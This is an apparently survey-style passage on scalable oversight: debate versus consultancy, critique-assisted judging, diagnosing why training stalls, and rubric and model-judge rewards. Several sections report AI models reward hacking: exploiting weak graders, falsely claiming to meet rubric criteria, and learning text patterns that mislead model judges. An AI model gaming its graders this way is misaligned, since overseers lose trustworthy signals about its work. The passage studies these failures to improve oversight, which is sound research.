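Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In many of them, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a finding that judges agree more often with stronger consultants and so become less accurate.

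Debate did well in early experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Its advantage was much smaller when everyone had the same information, which suggests that the debaters had helped mainly by quoting the hidden text.

Two recent studies tested human judges without relying on a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

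In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on ten obscure scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

| Human judges | Before | After |
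| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Several judges with a weighted vote, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The first gain, from 41.3% to 57.6%, could be due to guessing. Every question had two options, so judges who forgot everything and guessed again would have scored about 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges, and with that many, 57.6% is within sampling error of 50%. The improvement on related subtopics wasn't statistically significant either. The weighted vote is the study's best evidence that debate can lead people to correct answers.

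AI judges benefited less. Without an induced belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When similar AI judges deliberated, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one.

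*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the first model defended its own solution without a critic. No model had to argue against its own assessment of the solution, which makes this a fairer comparison than one with assigned positions. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

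| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

In the three pairs that gained from debate, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Where debate helped, it did so mostly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gives most of the benefit with less computation.

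Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The condition is also hard to check on hard-to-verify tasks, where it matters most, because measuring whether the critic beats the judge requires problems with known answers, and these tasks have few of them.

Critiques can help people too. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which evaluators who read a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people critique critiques. A small Qwen model correctly answered 46.1% of mathematics questions from a Chinese university entrance exam. People who critiqued its answers reached the right conclusion 53.1% of the time, and people who critiqued the model's own critiques did so 56.3% of the time. Each extra level helped a little, but about 44% of the final judgements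 were still wrong.

All of these tests hold the models fixed, though the original proposal was to train them by debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains models using a solution, a critique, a rebuttal and a verdict from an AI judge. It finds less reward hacking, in which models learn to earn high rewards without doing the task well. But Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge made a model more accurate at mathematics while the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

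## How can one tell which limit applies, and what helps?

A developer whose model has stopped improving can buy more labels, hire different graders, run more attempts, write out worked solutions or let the judge hear an opposing argument. Each of these solves only some problems, so it helps to find out first why the model stopped improving.

### A diagnostic procedure

The definitions of the limits suggest a procedure, though it isn't an established standard. A developer can take a task where training missed a known good solution, and compare that solution's scores with those of the trained model's solution.

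1. Score both on fresh feedback, meaning new scores from the same source that played no part in training. If the good solution doesn't score higher, the feedback doesn't single it out.
2. If it does score higher, score both on the training sample. If the good solution loses its lead there, there was too little feedback, and the model fitted accidents of the sample.
3. If the good solution scores higher on both, the feedback favoured it all along and training still missed it, so search or computation failed.

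Here are three invented sets of scores.

| Good solution and trained model, fresh feedback | The same, training sample | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% and 78% | Not needed | The feedback doesn't single out the good solution |
| 80% and 72% | 81% and 90% | Too little feedback |
| 80% and 55% | 80% and 56% | Search or computation failed |

The gaps have to be larger than the sampling error. With 100 fresh cases for each solution, the difference between 80% and 72% has a standard error of six points. Reducing that to two points takes about 1,000 cases per solution.

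Multiplying long numbers is an example of a failed search. The schoolbook method solves every problem correctly, but *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) proves that a transformer trained by gradient descent on final answers needs a number of training steps that grows exponentially with the number of digits. The paper cites experiments in which training succeeded once the examples showed the intermediate steps.

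The procedure assumes that the known solution is better than the model's. If the model's solution is actually better, it should score higher on fresh feedback, so the developer needs independent grounds for thinking it is worse. The last diagnosis covers both the yes/no lock, where the learner needs more tries, and the password hash, where it needs more computation. It also covers a model that can't express the good solution, though the developer can rule that out by training the model on the solution directly.

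### Four further checks

**Regrading the same outputs** measures random error. If each verdict is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, two gradings disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), so 18% disagreement implies an error rate of 10%. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, which would mean an error rate of about 15% if errors were equally likely for every paper. Regrading misses any error that the graders share, such as when a program rejects the same correct answer every time.

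**Comparing the feedback with expert labels** reveals systematic error, and the expert only needs to grade a sample. Suppose a checker accepts 600 answers, all correctly, and rejects 1,000. An expert regrades a random 100 of the rejected answers and finds that 30 are right. The checker has then rejected about 300 right answers and accepted 600, so it rejects about a third of all right answers. Cai and colleagues cite a dataset in which more than 38% of the answers a checker had rejected were right.

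Experts can share the graders' mistakes, and the comparison will not reveal those mistakes. A comparison made before training can also overstate the graders' accuracy, because training moves the model towards outputs that the graders misjudge. Experts should therefore also check outputs from late in training.

**Measuring pass@k**, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, shows whether the starting model ever finds a good solution. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts needs more attempts, but if it fails 10,000 times, training probably needs to start from a better model. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses and magnifies the checker's errors. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, 92% of the problems a model can't solve will look solved within 256 attempts.

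A developer can tell which limit applies by varying feedback and computing separately. If doubling the feedback helps and doubling the computing doesn't, feedback is the bottleneck, and vice versa. In reinforcement learning, extra training steps normally collect extra rewards, so the developer has to reuse the same scored attempts to vary computing alone. Progress can be invisible, as it was for the networks whose error on parity stayed flat for thousands of steps. If the feedback is biased, extra computing can raise the score while the work gets worse, so the developer needs an independent grader to measure the result.

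Training can also be slow when scores are correct but too close together. A reward model is a network trained to predict people's ratings. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model's scores barely vary among the starting model's responses, the responses' true quality rises slowly, no matter how accurately the scores rank them. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can improve quality faster.

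### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Sign | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | Regrading changes the verdicts | More graders for each output |
| Systematic errors | Graders agree with one another but not with experts | Different graders, or criteria for what the present ones overlook |
| Too little feedback | The good solution leads only on fresh feedback | More episodes, meaning more scored attempts at more tasks |
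| Successes too rare | Pass@k stays near zero | A better starting model, or easier tasks first |
| Final answers hide the method | More answers and more computing both fail | Shown steps |
| Work too complex for the judge | Verdicts change when the judge gets more time or help | Assisted judges, for example with critiques or debate |

More labels from a biased grader do not correct the bias. If graders prefer padded proposals to better short ones, extra labels only train the model to pad more reliably.

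Other mismatches waste money less obviously. If graders err at random, replacing them with others who also err at random gains nothing that averaging wouldn't. If the model succeeds once in a trillion attempts, doubling the attempts makes no practical difference. An assisted judge adds little when anyone can check an answer but the model produces no right ones. Worked solutions from a biased expert would carry the bias into every step.

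### Five kinds of hard-to-verify task

"Hard to verify" can mean that the feedback is slow, rare, noisy, biased or impossible to check, and each calls for something different.

Slow feedback, such as the result of a long diet trial, is reliable when it arrives. A developer can run many trials at once or train on an early sign, such as weight after a month, but the early sign may be biased.

Feedback can be rare even when it is fast. A program can check a formal proof in seconds, but a model attempting a hard theorem may fail every time. Practice on easier theorems might help in that case, but a faster checker won't.

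Peer review is noisy, and more reviewers would reduce the noise. It is also biased if the reviewers are language models. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

For some tasks, nobody can check the work, even with plenty of time and money. The safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe may be of this kind. A developer can't run the diagnostic procedure on such a task, because the procedure needs a known good solution. The developer can instead run it on similar tasks with known answers, or divide the task into parts that someone can check, but neither approach guarantees anything about the original task.

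### A worked case: research proposals

Training a model to write research proposals involves several of these problems at once. The best test of a proposal is to carry it out, which is slow. Experts can judge the written proposal instead, but they disagree, and they can be wrong in the same direction.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, replaced the slow test with rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. They used language models to extract a research goal from each published paper, along with ten things a good plan should include. Their machine-learning training set has 6,872 goals. The model they trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was given only the goal. A frozen copy of it was also given the rubric and graded each plan. An item passed only if the plan satisfied it and that part of the plan met seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked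 flaws. The reward was the share of items passed, minus a penalty if the plan exceeded 750 words or broke the required format.

Twenty-five experts then compared the model's plans for 100 goals from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Three experts judged each goal, each spending up to 45 minutes, for a total of 225 hours. At that pace, having an expert read eight plans for every training goal would take about 20,000 hours, so the team used a model as the grader during training.

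To find out what limits this training, one can start with a known good solution. In tests on a smaller model, the team used reference plans that another model had written with access to the paper.

| Plans | Rubric items satisfied, judged by Claude-4-Sonnet |
| --- | --- |
| Reference plans | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after imitating the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning with the 30B grader | 29.7% |

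Goel and colleagues found that the reference plans were poor solutions because they were vague and left out important details. Imitating them made the small model worse. The fact that the trained model beats these plans therefore doesn't show that the rubrics fail to single out good ones.

A better reference would be a plan that someone has carried out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model. Before the work was done, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the model's ideas at 6.00 and the experts' at 4.83, according to figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Afterwards, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. The experts' lead wasn't statistically significant, but scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas. Judgements of proposals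 on paper therefore seem to favour language models' ideas.

The further checks help to locate the problem in Goel and colleagues' training.

Individual verdicts were noisy, but averaging over many goals still gives a clear result. The three experts were unanimous on only 33 of the 100 goals, fewer than the 37 expected if each verdict were an independent draw with a 70% chance of favouring the trained model. Ties may explain some of the low agreement.

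The grader also made a systematic error. It gave the plans rising scores for efficiency in cost and effort, while Claude-4-Sonnet gave them falling scores. The human experts likewise preferred the trained model's plan for feasibility only 36.4% of the time. More scores from the same grader would have made the problem worse.

The rubric gives partial credit, so the rarity of full success wasn't a problem. If the small model satisfied each of the ten items independently 12% of the time, it would satisfy all of them about once in 1.6 billion attempts, and it would have learned nothing from a pass/fail reward.

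Computation was a limit at first. With the same grader, removing a penalty that kept the small model close to its starting point raised its score from 23.3% to 29.7%, so the feedback contained information that training had not been using. In the main run, however, the stronger judge's scores stopped following the grader's after about 120 steps, and later plans included unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

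These results suggest stopping early, using a different grader for cost and feasibility, and carrying out a random sample of the plans. The sample would be slow and expensive, but it is needed only to show which grader best predicts real outcomes, not to supply the training rewards, so a modest number of results may be enough.

### How models exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated grader errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models regraded the answers with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the team took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

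| Training grader | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | The same, science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Under the weak grader, the medical model's score on a separate test, HealthBench, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The grader's typical errors were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion and giving credit for something the answer never stated. Larger models didn't help, as versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters ended up exploiting the weak grader about as much as the one with seven billion.

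Even with the strong grader, a problem remained that better grading can't solve. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained medical model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but when judges from the same three models didn't have the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, but it is consistent with the judges' findings. If the judges without the rubric are right, then by the diagnostic procedure this feedback fails to single out the better answer.

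Adding up the criteria creates another gap, because easy criteria can compensate for critical ones. A proposal that meets nine easy criteria out of ten but has no control group scores 90%, although the omission makes the study worthless. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem and discusses grouping criteria so that a response gets credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training.

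Some models learn to claim they have met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports such claims even in responses that lack the required derivation, and regrades those responses with a judge that must quote supporting text. Late in training, all eight responses to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric no longer separated them.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then calculated how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without being given it. In all four main runs, the difference tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The weak grader's own scores kept rising, so they didn't show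 when to stop training.

### Model judges and self-verification

Models can learn to mislead both a weak grader and the stronger judge commonly used as a safeguard against it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated the model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then used these judges to train other models. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a score, and others did not. On a fixed set of test answers, the two kinds agreed with the standard to a similar degree.

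During training, models trained by judges that didn't reason earned rising scores from those judges but falling scores from the standard, while models trained by reasoning judges scored highly with both. The team discovered only by reading the outputs that the latter models had learned a pattern of text that misled the judges instead of answering well. One small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a creative-writing test scored by a third judge, GPT-4.1. The same pattern therefore misled three judges from two companies. A held-out model judge, such as the one Goel and colleagues used to decide when to stop, can detect exploitation but can't rule it out.

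Proofs are a more promising case because one can ask a judge to point to a specific error. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and looks for flaws in them before finishing. A trained verifier grades the proofs, and a further check tests whether the flaws the verifier reports are real, since it could otherwise be rewarded for inventing them. The system performs strongly on competition mathematics, but its developers say that significant challenges remain for research problems. The writer, verifier and checker could also all make the same mistake.

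Other teams convert open-ended work into a task with a checkable answer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns it into a choice between given responses and reports average gains over RLHF of 2.6 and 3.29 points for two models across seven benchmarks. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) uses an identification game and reports gains in summarising, creative writing and mathematics. *Writing-Zero* (2025) uses a model judge that compares pairs of texts using principles of good writing it sets out itself. All three make feedback easier to collect, but the feedback can identify good writing only if the substitute task or the judge does.

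### When only experts can judge

Kirgis and colleagues show what it takes to judge open-ended research reliably. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, $3,000 of credit for running the model and six days for each question. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help but abandoned their best ideas after small, weak tests. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

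The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and reviews this deep take days, so the team could study only two papers, far too few to train on. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach, although the scores leave little doubt.

AI reviewers are the obvious cheaper substitute for experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the experts' objections. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. The same reviewer still needs to be tested on a paper known to be good, as in the diagnostic procedure. One of the outside AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts, so different AI reviewers' verdicts aren't interchangeable.

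Better reviews might not have fixed these papers. When the agents were told that their research design was unsound, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. The feedback contained useful information, but the agents failed to search for a better approach.

### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Much of this difficulty would disappear if training on mathematics and code also improved a model at tasks nobody can check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a mild version of this idea. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the rewards.

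| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Competition problems (AIME) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answers checked by a program | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half of each | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

On two tests of conversation, training on mathematics produced 45% and 71% of the gain that training on conversation did. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap. Another team trained a model on 46 times as many checkable questions, and it scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Training on conversation transferred better, improving mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may already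 recognise sound reasoning.

The base model could barely hold a conversation before these gains, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in a usable form. The conversation tests were also scored by model judges, which have the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues found. Finally, people can judge ordinary conversation, unlike a safety assessment.

There is also evidence of transfer within each kind of task. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training on 1,700 coding tasks raised a model's scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 points, though the 20-point gain was only four more tasks solved on a 20-task benchmark. All of these tasks are checkable. Among open-ended tasks, Goel and colleagues found that practice on medical research plans improved machine learning research plans by 15%, as scored by a panel of models using rubrics.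 That could reflect a general skill at either planning or satisfying rubrics.

Kirgis and colleagues studied agents that were very good at the checkable part of research but poor at deciding what was worth doing, which is evidence that training on checkable tasks doesn't easily improve judgement. But comparing two abilities in finished systems doesn't show how much worse their judgement would have been without that training. A direct test would be to train a model only on checkable tasks and have experts grade its open-ended work before and after. This test isn't possible for work that even experts can't judge.
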